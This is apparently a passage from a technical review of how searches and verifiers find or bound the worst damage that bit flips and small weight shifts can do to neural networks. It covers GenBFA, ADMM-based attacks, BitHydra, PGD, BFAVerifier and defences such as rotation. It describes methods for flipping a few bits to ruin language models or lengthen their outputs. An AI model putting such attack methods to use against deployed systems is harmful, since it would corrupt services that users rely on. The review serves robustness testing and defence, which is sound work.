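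One remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial sets in each round instead of one. In the first network, keeping the two best single flips would find the worst pair, because the search would extend B as well as A. Keeping two sets roughly doubles the number of tests in later rounds.

A tester can also try every pair among the top candidates. A list of 100 candidates has 4,950 pairs, which would take about 11 hours to test at SBFA's speed on Qwen3-14B. Testing all 161,700 triples would take about 15 days. These tests would reveal candidates that cancel or reinforce each other, but a weight that looks harmless alone is unlikely to be on the list.

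### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search compares whole sets of changes. It starts with a population of sets, measures the damage each one causes, and keeps the most damaging. It then makes new sets by combining those and altering them at random, and repeats. The number of tests is roughly the population size times the number of rounds, so 100 sets over 100 rounds would need about 10,000 tests, a hundred times as many as one round of SBFA.

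To reduce the work, GenBFA (Das et al.) ranks the layers, chooses a subset of weights, and runs the evolutionary search only on those. In an 8-bit Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this cut 5,872 candidate flips to the three that ruined the model. Testing every set of three among the 5,872 would have taken about 34 billion tests, or more than a thousand years at one test per second.

Shrinking a large set has an advantage over building one up from single changes, because weights that do harm only in combination can all be in the set from the start. In both tiny networks, starting with all three changes and dropping the one whose removal leaves the highest loss gives the worst pair, B and C.

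However, GenBFA cannot find a harmful combination that includes a weight outside its initial subset. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

### Choosing all the flips at once

In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), Bai, Wu and colleagues treat the choice of which bits to flip as a single optimisation problem. Each stored bit is a variable that must be 0 or 1, and at most k bits may differ from the original. They want the network to give one chosen image a particular wrong label while still labelling other images correctly, which is a narrower aim than general damage.

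Gradients are of little direct use for variables that can only be 0 or 1, so the method lets each bit take values in between and adds two conditions:

- Every bit lies between 0 and 1.
- The sum of (bit − ½)² over all V bits equals V ÷ 4.

Together, these conditions allow each bit to be only 0 or 1. A bit with a value from 0 to 1 contributes at most ¼ to the sum, and it contributes exactly ¼ only when it is 0 or 1. The sum can reach V ÷ 4 only if every bit contributes ¼.

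The solver, ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), works with several copies of the bits. One copy follows the gradient of the loss, while two others each satisfy one of the conditions. Penalties on differences between the copies gradually bring them together. All the flips can therefore influence one another throughout the search, and none is fixed early, as it would be in a greedy search.

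Bai and colleagues' joint optimisation method succeeded for every image tested in an 8-bit ResNet-18, using 7.37 bit flips on average and reducing accuracy on other images by 0.09%. This is good evidence that the method can find small sets of flips with a specific effect. The result is weaker evidence about the worst overall damage, because they searched only the 8,192 bits in the final-layer weights for two classes. The solver can also return a set that is better than similar sets but not the best one.

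The method needs much more memory on a large model because it stores about five numbers for each bit. Covering all 56 billion bits of an 8-bit model with 7 billion parameters would take more than a terabyte. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) applies the same solver to a problem that mixes 0-or-1 variables with continuous ones.

*BitHydra* adapts it to language models to make them generate longer answers. But after the joint optimisation, *BitHydra* ranks the bits, tests the top ones individually, and keeps the single best flip. Testing bits individually takes less computation than testing sets of them, but it loses much of the advantage of choosing flips jointly.

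### Small shifts of many parameters

If every parameter may shift slightly, the number of possible combinations is unlimited, but the changes are small enough for the gradient to be a good guide to each step. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD, for projected gradient descent. If no parameter may move by more than ρ, it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting shift for each parameter, between −ρ and ρ.
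2. Run a forward and backward pass on the shifted network.
3. Move every parameter by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted range, by resetting any shift above ρ to ρ and any below −ρ to −ρ.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the shift that gave the highest loss.

Each step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so 30 steps take about as much as 90 forward passes, however many parameters there are. Each step shifts all the parameters together, using a gradient computed with the earlier shifts in place.

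The result of a gradient search depends on where it starts. In the two-weight network, the trained minimum is at w₁ = 1/3 and w₂ = 3, and each weight can move by up to 0.1 from there. Both gradients are zero at the minimum, so a search that starts there never moves. If the search starts with both weights slightly higher, it keeps raising them and ends with a loss of 0.47. If it starts with both slightly lower, it keeps lowering them and ends with a loss of 0.42.

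The second result is a local maximum. No small step from there increases the loss, but a higher loss exists elsewhere in the permitted range. Running the search from several random starting points increases the chance of finding that higher loss, but the computation rises in proportion to the number of starts.

### Small errors in compute-in-memory chips

Compute-in-memory chips make such shifts a practical concern. They store weights in a grid of memory devices that also carry out the multiplications, which saves the energy of moving data between memory and processor. The devices never hold exactly the intended values, so engineers write each value, read it back, and correct it until the error is within a set tolerance. According to research cited in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022), this keeps the average accuracy loss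 below 0.5%.

They asked how bad the worst permitted combination of errors could be if each weight was off by at most 0.03. Their search tries to minimise the number of correct classifications. Since that count has no useful gradient, they replaced it with a smoother measure. For each image, the measure is based on the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for any other class:

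max(score for correct class − highest other score, 0)

The search lowers the sum of this quantity over all images. (The published formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would reward correct answers, so it is probably a misprint.) Once the network misclassifies an image, that image contributes zero, so the search concentrates on those it still classifies correctly.

Yan and colleagues tested a digit classifier, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and one Tiny ImageNet classifier. In all four, the search found permitted changes that pushed the error rate close to 100%. The worst of 100,000 random combinations gave a much lower error rate, even though the average of the random results had stabilized.

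An earlier version of PGD for weights lowered accuracy only to the level of guessing. The choice of loss may explain this. A network that gives every image the same label can have a very high cross-entropy loss, but it still gets a tenth of the images right when there are ten equally common classes. With the measure that Yan and colleagues used, the search keeps changing the weights until the network gets those images wrong too.

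A search can usually show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Here the error rate it found is already close to the maximum of 100%, so the true worst case cannot be much worse. The finding applies to the images and tolerance used, and it does not show how often such a combination would occur in real chips.

*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and draws the same conclusion about random testing. The review summarises the original study's results and shares three authors with it, so it is not independent confirmation. It also argues that the absolute worst case can be too rare to serve as an engineering target, and suggests measuring the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips would exceed, which random sampling can estimate.

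The review also describes SWIM, which uses a Taylor-based score to decide which devices to check and correct. This takes less time than checking every device. Choosing weights by size often worked poorly because size did not reliably predict the loss of accuracy.

### A comparison on 120 simulated optical networks

The most detailed comparison of random testing and search is *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers simulated networks that predict physical quantities, such as the pressure of a fluid. These networks do part of their calculation with light, using lenses and programmable masks in four of their layers.

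Each optical layer has eight settings that could be slightly off because of manufacturing or alignment errors, including the focus, the tilt and the position of the mask. Four layers have 32 settings, each with its own tolerance, so the search had 32 dimensions. This is far fewer than the number of parameters in the networks, because each setting affects many of the network's calculations at once. Roy and colleagues chose representative tolerances and did not build or measure a device.

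They trained 120 models, covering four prediction tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. For each model they compared the errors of 1,000 random devices, all within tolerance, with the error of the worst device that several searches could find:

| Search | How it works | Evaluations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners | Sets every setting to one end of its range | 200 |
| Coordinate ascent | Switches one setting at a time to its other end and keeps improvements | 1,024 |
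| Differential evolution | Combines members of a population, in three runs | 9,984 |
| CMA-ES | Samples from a cloud of points and reshapes it around the worst ones, in four runs | 4,800 |
| PGD | Takes 30 gradient steps from each of eight starting points | 248 |

The searches chose their device using 64 test examples, and the researchers then measured its error on the remaining examples. The random devices had a slight advantage, because the comparison used whichever of them had the highest error on those same remaining examples.

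In every model, the searched device had a larger error than all 1,000 random ones. The ratio between its error and the worst random error ranged from 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63. More random testing did not close the gap:

| Random devices tested | Models | Searched error ÷ worst random error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 1.08 to 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 1.06 to 2.71 |
| 16,256, the same number of tests as the search | 24 | 1.21 to 2.26 |
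| 16,256, all at corners | 24 | 1.00 to 1.90 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.45 to 2.12 |

The ratios do not fall steadily down the table because the lower rows cover fewer models and because their random device was chosen on the 64 examples, as in the searches.

The gap between random testing and search could affect an engineering decision. In a task that involved predicting conditions in a heat exchanger, there were 11 models for which none of the 1,000 random devices had an error above 1% in the average pressure, but a search aimed at that quantity found a device that did. The average error could also be misleading. When Roy and colleagues widened the tolerances eightfold, the average error across random devices rose by a factor of 1.04 to 1.75, while the error found by search rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

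### Which search worked best

The best search depended on how Roy and colleagues had trained the model. Five of the six training methods exposed the model to random settings from the whole tolerance range. For these models, PGD was the strongest single method on three of the four tasks. Thirty PGD steps from one starting point near the centre of the range reached 97% to 100% of the highest error any search found. No method dominated on the fourth task, predicting the flow in a box with a moving lid.

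The starting point mattered here too, because the gradient for the mask's position is zero when the mask is perfectly aligned. Roy and colleagues therefore started the search slightly off centre.

The sixth training method kept all 32 settings at their intended values. Coordinate ascent found the worst device for 13 of the 20 models trained this way. Their highest errors seem to lie at or near the corners of the range. Roy and colleagues tested four of these models with 16,256 random corners, and in each the worst corner's error was within about 3% of the error found by the search.

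Checking corners was a less reliable way to find the worst devices for many of the other models. Some of their worst devices had a nearly perfect mask position but extreme values for some other settings. A search limited to devices with every setting at an extreme would have missed them.

A first-order estimate could not reliably replace any of these searches. Roy and colleagues measured the slope for each setting at the centre and added up the predicted effects. The total ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the error of the searched device.

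Search also helped to improve the models. Further training on a mixture of random devices and devices found with two gradient steps gave the lowest searched error for every task and seed. Depending on the task, this error was on average 13% to 44% lower than after further training on random devices alone. The improvement also held against searches not used in training.

The main comparison was simulated and limited to one fixed draw of the small random errors in each device. With 20 new draws, the settings found by the search still did more damage on average than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models.

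### Why more dimensions make random tests weaker

Roy and colleagues offer a rough explanation for the gap. Suppose there are D settings, each of which can raise or lower the error by up to 1 unit, and their effects simply add up. In the worst case all of them raise it, by a total of D. In a random device they mostly cancel, leaving a typical deviation of √(D ÷ 3), and the worst of N random devices is about √(2 ln N) times that. Dividing the worst case by the worst random result gives

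√(3D ÷ (2 ln N))

For 32 settings and 1,000 random devices, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.6. This ratio applies only to the rise above the average error. The observed ratios for models trained on the whole tolerance range were 2.0 to 5.4, so the formula is only a rough guide to the gap.

The formula also suggests why random tests did so badly on the compute-in-memory chips. With a million independent weights and 100,000 random tests, the ratio is about 360. The effects of real weight errors do not simply add up, but random errors in a million weights will almost never all push in the harmful direction.

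When Roy and colleagues forced all four layers to share the same eight settings, the error found by the search was only 1.07 to 1.44 times the highest error among 200 random devices. On two of the three tasks, the error found by the search stayed almost the same, and the gap narrowed because the random devices' errors rose closer to it.

A large neural network is therefore harder to test at random than the optical models, and most of the searches that worked on those models would be impractical on it. Coordinate ascent needs 32 tests to try every setting of an optical model once, but would need billions to try every parameter of a language model. PGD still gets the gradient for all of them from one backward pass. The tester would have to rely on PGD without knowing whether coordinate ascent would have found a worse combination, as it did in most of the models trained at fixed settings.

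Even in 32 dimensions, the searches had not clearly found the worst device, because differential evolution and CMA-ES were still finding higher errors when they reached their limits. Any error that a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so another permitted change could be more harmful. Ruling that out requires a method that gives an upper bound on the damage.

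## Can anyone be sure that nothing worse was missed?

A search that finds a damaging change proves that the network has a weakness, because anyone can repeat the change and measure the damage. Finding no such change is only weak evidence that the network is robust, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum or skipped a harmful parameter whose gradient was zero.

A search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Certainty requires an upper bound, a level of damage that no permitted change can exceed. Upper-bound methods calculate a range that must contain the network's output under every permitted change.

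It is easy to be sure in the two-weight network. If each weight may shift by up to 0.1, w₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and w₂ lies between 2.9 and 3.1. With an input of 2, the intermediate value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output lies between 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.32 and 1.2 × 3.1 = 3.72. The correct answer is 2, so the loss cannot exceed (3.72 − 2)², or about 2.96. Raising both weights by 0.1 produces that loss, so no permitted shift is worse. In larger networks, there is usually a gap between the largest loss found and the calculated upper bound, and the true worst case lies somewhere in that gap.

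### How BFAVerifier checks bit flips

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to quantised networks in a program called BFAVerifier. The user chooses a region of inputs, such as one image with small variations in its pixels, and a maximum number of flips within one parameter. The program then takes each parameter in turn:

1. Find every value that the permitted flips could give the parameter, and draw one range around the negative values and another around the rest.
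2. Carry each range forward through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on the outputs.
3. If the correct class must score highest throughout a range, mark that range as safe.
4. If the limits are too loose to prove this, split the range at its midpoint and check each half, continuing down to single values if necessary.
5. Send any parameter that still has an unproved value to an exact solver.

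A network with three weights shows why splitting helps. The network multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ = 0.3, then multiplies the result by 1 to score class A and by 0.4 to score class B. The scores are 0.3 and 0.12, so it chooses A. It stores w₁ in 4 bits as the integer 3, or `0011`, with a step size of 0.1. Flipping one bit can change w₁ to 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 or −0.5.

| Range for w₁ | Score A | Score B | Lowest A minus highest B | Result |
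|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.04 to 0.28 | −0.18 | Too loose, so split |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.02 | Safe |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.42 | Safe |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | Not safe |

The range from 0.1 to 0.7 fails because the calculation compares the lowest A with the highest B, and no single value of w₁ produces both. The actual gap between the scores never falls below 0.06. A narrower range reduces the error from such impossible combinations.

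BFAVerifier computes tighter limits than the ones in this table. It writes each limit as a linear formula in the values of earlier layers, which accounts for A and B rising together. It could therefore verify the whole range from 0.1 to 0.7 without splitting it. The formulas become approximate when a ReLU unit could be on or off within the range.

In the toy network, −0.5 is a real failure, because B then scores higher than A. In a real network, an unproved value may be harmful or may only look harmful because the limits are loose. BFAVerifier settles the matter with mixed-integer linear programming, which searches for numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions when some of the numbers must be whole. Each possible flip gets a switch that is either 0 or 1, and exactly one switch must be on:

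w₁ = 0.3 − 0.1s₁ − 0.2s₂ + 0.4s₃ − 0.8s₄

Other conditions describe the rest of the network and the input region, and require the answer to be wrong. If the conditions have no solution, no permitted flip can cause a wrong answer in that region. Any solution gives a specific flip and an input for which it causes a wrong answer.

### What BFAVerifier proved

Zhang and colleagues compared the range calculation with a simpler method that checks each possible change separately. They used 28 networks that classify digits, with up to 6 million parameters, but sampled only 100 weights and up to 100 biases (constants added to a unit's input) from each layer. With 8-bit parameters, the range calculation took 14.8 GPU-hours and the separate checks took 488.2. With 4-bit parameters, they took 14.2 and 72.9. The range calculation saved more time at 8 bits because up to four bit flips can change an 8-bit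 parameter in 162 ways but a 4-bit parameter in only 15. It also cleared essentially every parameter that the separate checks cleared.

BFAVerifier checked every parameter in six smaller networks, all 8-bit digit classifiers with 8,280 to 52,460 parameters. Each network was tested on 20 images, allowing one bit flip. Of these 120 cases, BFAVerifier proved 51 safe and found a flip that changed the label in the other 69. On average it cleared more than 99% of the parameters in each network, but one unsafe parameter is enough to fail a case.

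These results also give an upper bound on the loss of accuracy. For one classifier, BFAVerifier proved that 11 of the 20 images keep their labels whichever single bit flips, so one flip can change at most nine labels. The worst flip may change fewer, because the other nine images may each need a different flip.

The researchers also tested ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They chose 55 combinations of a network and a safety property that held before any flips, and checked each with up to one, two and four flips in a single parameter. BFAVerifier gave a definite answer for 147 of the 165 tasks and ran out of time after an hour on the other 18. It proved 14 tasks safe, and in the remaining 133 it found a change to a single parameter that would break the property.

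Two digit classifiers with about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters were near the limit of what it could check completely. It solved 326 of 360 tasks on the smaller one and 306 of 360 on the larger. (The published table lists all 360 as solved for the smaller network, but also lists 34 that ran out of time.)

### Why these proofs do not reach large models

The range calculation repeats its analysis for every parameter, so the work grows roughly with the square of the network's size, as it does in exhaustive testing. On the two larger classifiers, it took about 34 minutes for each region of varied inputs. If the same growth continued, the calculation would take more than 200,000 years per region for a model with 7 billion parameters on the same hardware.

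Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact solver's task is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. The solver is practical only when the range calculation leaves few parameters unresolved.

A proof also covers only the inputs and changes that the user specified. BFAVerifier checks one altered parameter at a time, so its proofs don't cover changes to two at once, and a network with 130,000 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs. BFAVerifier can handle the shared weights of image filters, but with looser limits. For networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, Zhang and colleagues use only the range calculation, which can prove safety but leaves other cases undecided.

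The researchers did not test floating-point networks, where flipping an exponent bit can create an enormous range of values. They argue that ordinary testing is more useful there because such networks almost always have a bit flip that ruins them. This is reasonable for an undefended network, but a proof would still be useful if a defence rejected enormous weights, because the remaining flips are harder to judge by testing.

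### Guarantees for small shifts

A different kind of guarantee covers small shifts in many weights at once. In 2020, Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, calculated how far every weight in a layer could move without changing the network's answer for a given input. (This is a different team from the one that built FKeras.)

One way to check is to choose a shift limit ε, then calculate the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is still higher than every other class's highest score, ε is safe. A binary search finds the largest ε that passes.

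For the last layer, the answer is exact and easy to calculate. Each score is a sum of weights times activations, so a shift of ε can lower the correct score by at most ε times the total size of the activations, and raise another score by the same amount. The largest safe shift is therefore

gap between the top two scores ÷ (2 × total size of the activations)

For a gap of 1.2 and activations with a total size of 60, the limit is 0.01.

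When the weights in an earlier layer shift, the effect has to pass through ReLU units. If a unit's input y could lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the method replaces ReLU's bent line with two straight ones:

- lower line: y × u ÷ (u − l)
- upper line: (y − l) × u ÷ (u − l)

For an input between −1 and 3, these lines are 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. They are 0.75 apart, although the real unit has only one output for each input. This gap widens the next layer's ranges, so more of its units could be either on or off. The bounds therefore become looser with every layer between the shifted weights and the output.

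Weng, Zhao and colleagues compared their guarantees with harmful changes that a search found in a ten-layer digit classifier:

| Layer shifted | Guaranteed safe shift | Largest weight change in the harmful example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |

The smallest harmful shift in each layer should lie between the two figures, which are very far apart for layer 7. Rounding a weight of 0.05 to bfloat16 can move it by up to 0.00012, about 60 times the shift guaranteed to be safe in that layer.

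The researchers' suggestion that earlier layers are more vulnerable explains only a small part of why the two columns fall together. From layer 10 to layer 7, the guarantee shrinks about 4,000-fold, but the harmful change becomes only 42% smaller, so most of the guarantee's fall probably comes from looser bounds. In the last layer, the calculation is exact, so the ninefold gap between the columns probably comes from the search. The search was for changes that mislabel chosen images without affecting others, and these may have to be larger than changes that mislabel one image by any means.

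Later work has tried to improve on this approach. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives limits on how much a bounded weight change can alter the gap between two class scores. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises those limits as much too imprecise, because they assume the worst case in every layer. It offers a formula for the smallest weight change that could alter a prediction. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights change. For example, if the gap between the top two scores is 1.2 and a weight change of size 1 can close it by at most 40, any change smaller than 0.03 is safe. The formula does not depend on a particular network design, but for a large model it needs a tight constant, since an overestimate makes the guaranteed safe change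 too small to be useful.

### Many uncertain parameters at once

Better software may not remove this gap in every case. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied how hard it is to decide whether any permitted combination of small parameter errors can push a network into an unsafe state. In the worst case, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists generally think that problem is harder than NP-complete ones, though nobody has proved it.

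The difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns. If the weights of the two-weight network are fixed, its output is 1.5x, which is linear in the unknown input x. If the weights are unknown too, the output is the nonlinear product w₁ × w₂ × x, so verification tools that rely on linear conditions can no longer describe the network exactly. Bit flips in a single parameter avoid this problem because the parameter has a short list of possible values, and a solver can give each value its own on/off variable.

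Wurm proves the result even for networks with no ReLU units, for which the usual questions about inputs are easy to answer. The problem stays just as hard when the permitted error shrinks as the network grows. This is a difficulty for makers of compute-in-memory chips, where every weight may be slightly off.

The proof concerns specially constructed networks in which some parameters are used in two places. It does not show that a typical trained network is this hard to check, and Wurm leaves open the case of a single uncertain parameter. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, the hard networks cannot in general be dismissed as rare coincidences that slight random changes would eliminate. That result also does not establish how hard it is to check networks trained on ordinary data.

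### Is it enough to protect what a search finds?

A search lists parameters that it has shown to be harmful, but it may miss others. BFAVerifier instead lists every parameter it cannot prove safe, so its list includes every harmful parameter within the limits of the check, though it may also include harmless ones.

For the ACAS Xu networks, an average of 0.1% to 2% of parameters remained on this list, depending on the safety property, or about 13 to 270 parameters in a network of roughly 13,000. Protecting all of them would guarantee that the property holds under the permitted flips in any one parameter. Zhang and colleagues found the highest share of these parameters in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks but in the middle layers of their small digit classifiers, so a fixed rule about which layers to protect would not suit both.

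For a large language model, a defender has to rely on the incomplete list from a search. Evidence is mixed on whether such a list is enough. Protecting about 1% of the weights was enough in three of the four image networks that Galil and colleagues tested, but Guo and colleagues still found flips that ruined a Llama model after excluding its most vulnerable weight matrix.

The amount of protection may explain some of the difference. One per cent of ResNet-50 is about 250,000 weights, far more than a search would normally identify. Galil and colleagues chose the weights with a general rule, so they also protected many similar weights that the search had not tested. A defender who protects only the parameters on a list of 100 candidates would probably benefit less.

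Partial protection is more useful against accidental errors than against deliberate ones. Suppose a model has 52 bits that would each ruin it if flipped, and a defender protects 40 of them. The chance that a random flip ruins the model falls by 77%, but an attacker who can flip any unprotected bit still has 12 to choose from. In practice, attackers often cannot choose freely, because only some memory cells flip easily. If one cell in a hundred can be flipped, independently of the others, protection lowers the chance that an attacker can flip at least one ruinous bit from 41% to 11%.

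Protection can also fail because the search covered the wrong kind of parameter. *Rotated Robustness* cites research in which existing protection for critical bits did not stop attacks on the scaling factors of quantised models. A defender should therefore include scaling factors, biases and other small groups of parameters in the search, even if they make up a tiny part of the model.

Another approach is to make individual weights less important instead of protecting a list of them. Liu and Chen tested their rotation defence by running Progressive Bit Search again on each defended model, giving the search access to the new weights and gradients. Without a defence, all eight language models reached a perplexity above 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. With rotation, six stayed below that level for all 100 flips, and the other two passed it after 79 and 99. FaR, a defence that rewires a small share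 of vulnerable connections, failed within 46 flips on every model. Liu and Chen kept this share low to limit overhead, so FaR might have done better with a higher one.

They also took three single flips known to ruin undefended models and worked out how to produce the same damage after rotation, which required between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. They point out that these figures are not a minimum for every possible attack, because a different set of changes might do similar damage with fewer flips. The defence also does not cover scaling factors, word embeddings or normalisation parameters.

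Protecting all of the model's memory avoids having to decide which parameters matter. Wurm notes that hardware designers already rely on redundancy and error-correcting codes instead of verification. But the error-correcting circuits in NVIDIA's processors cannot repair double errors.
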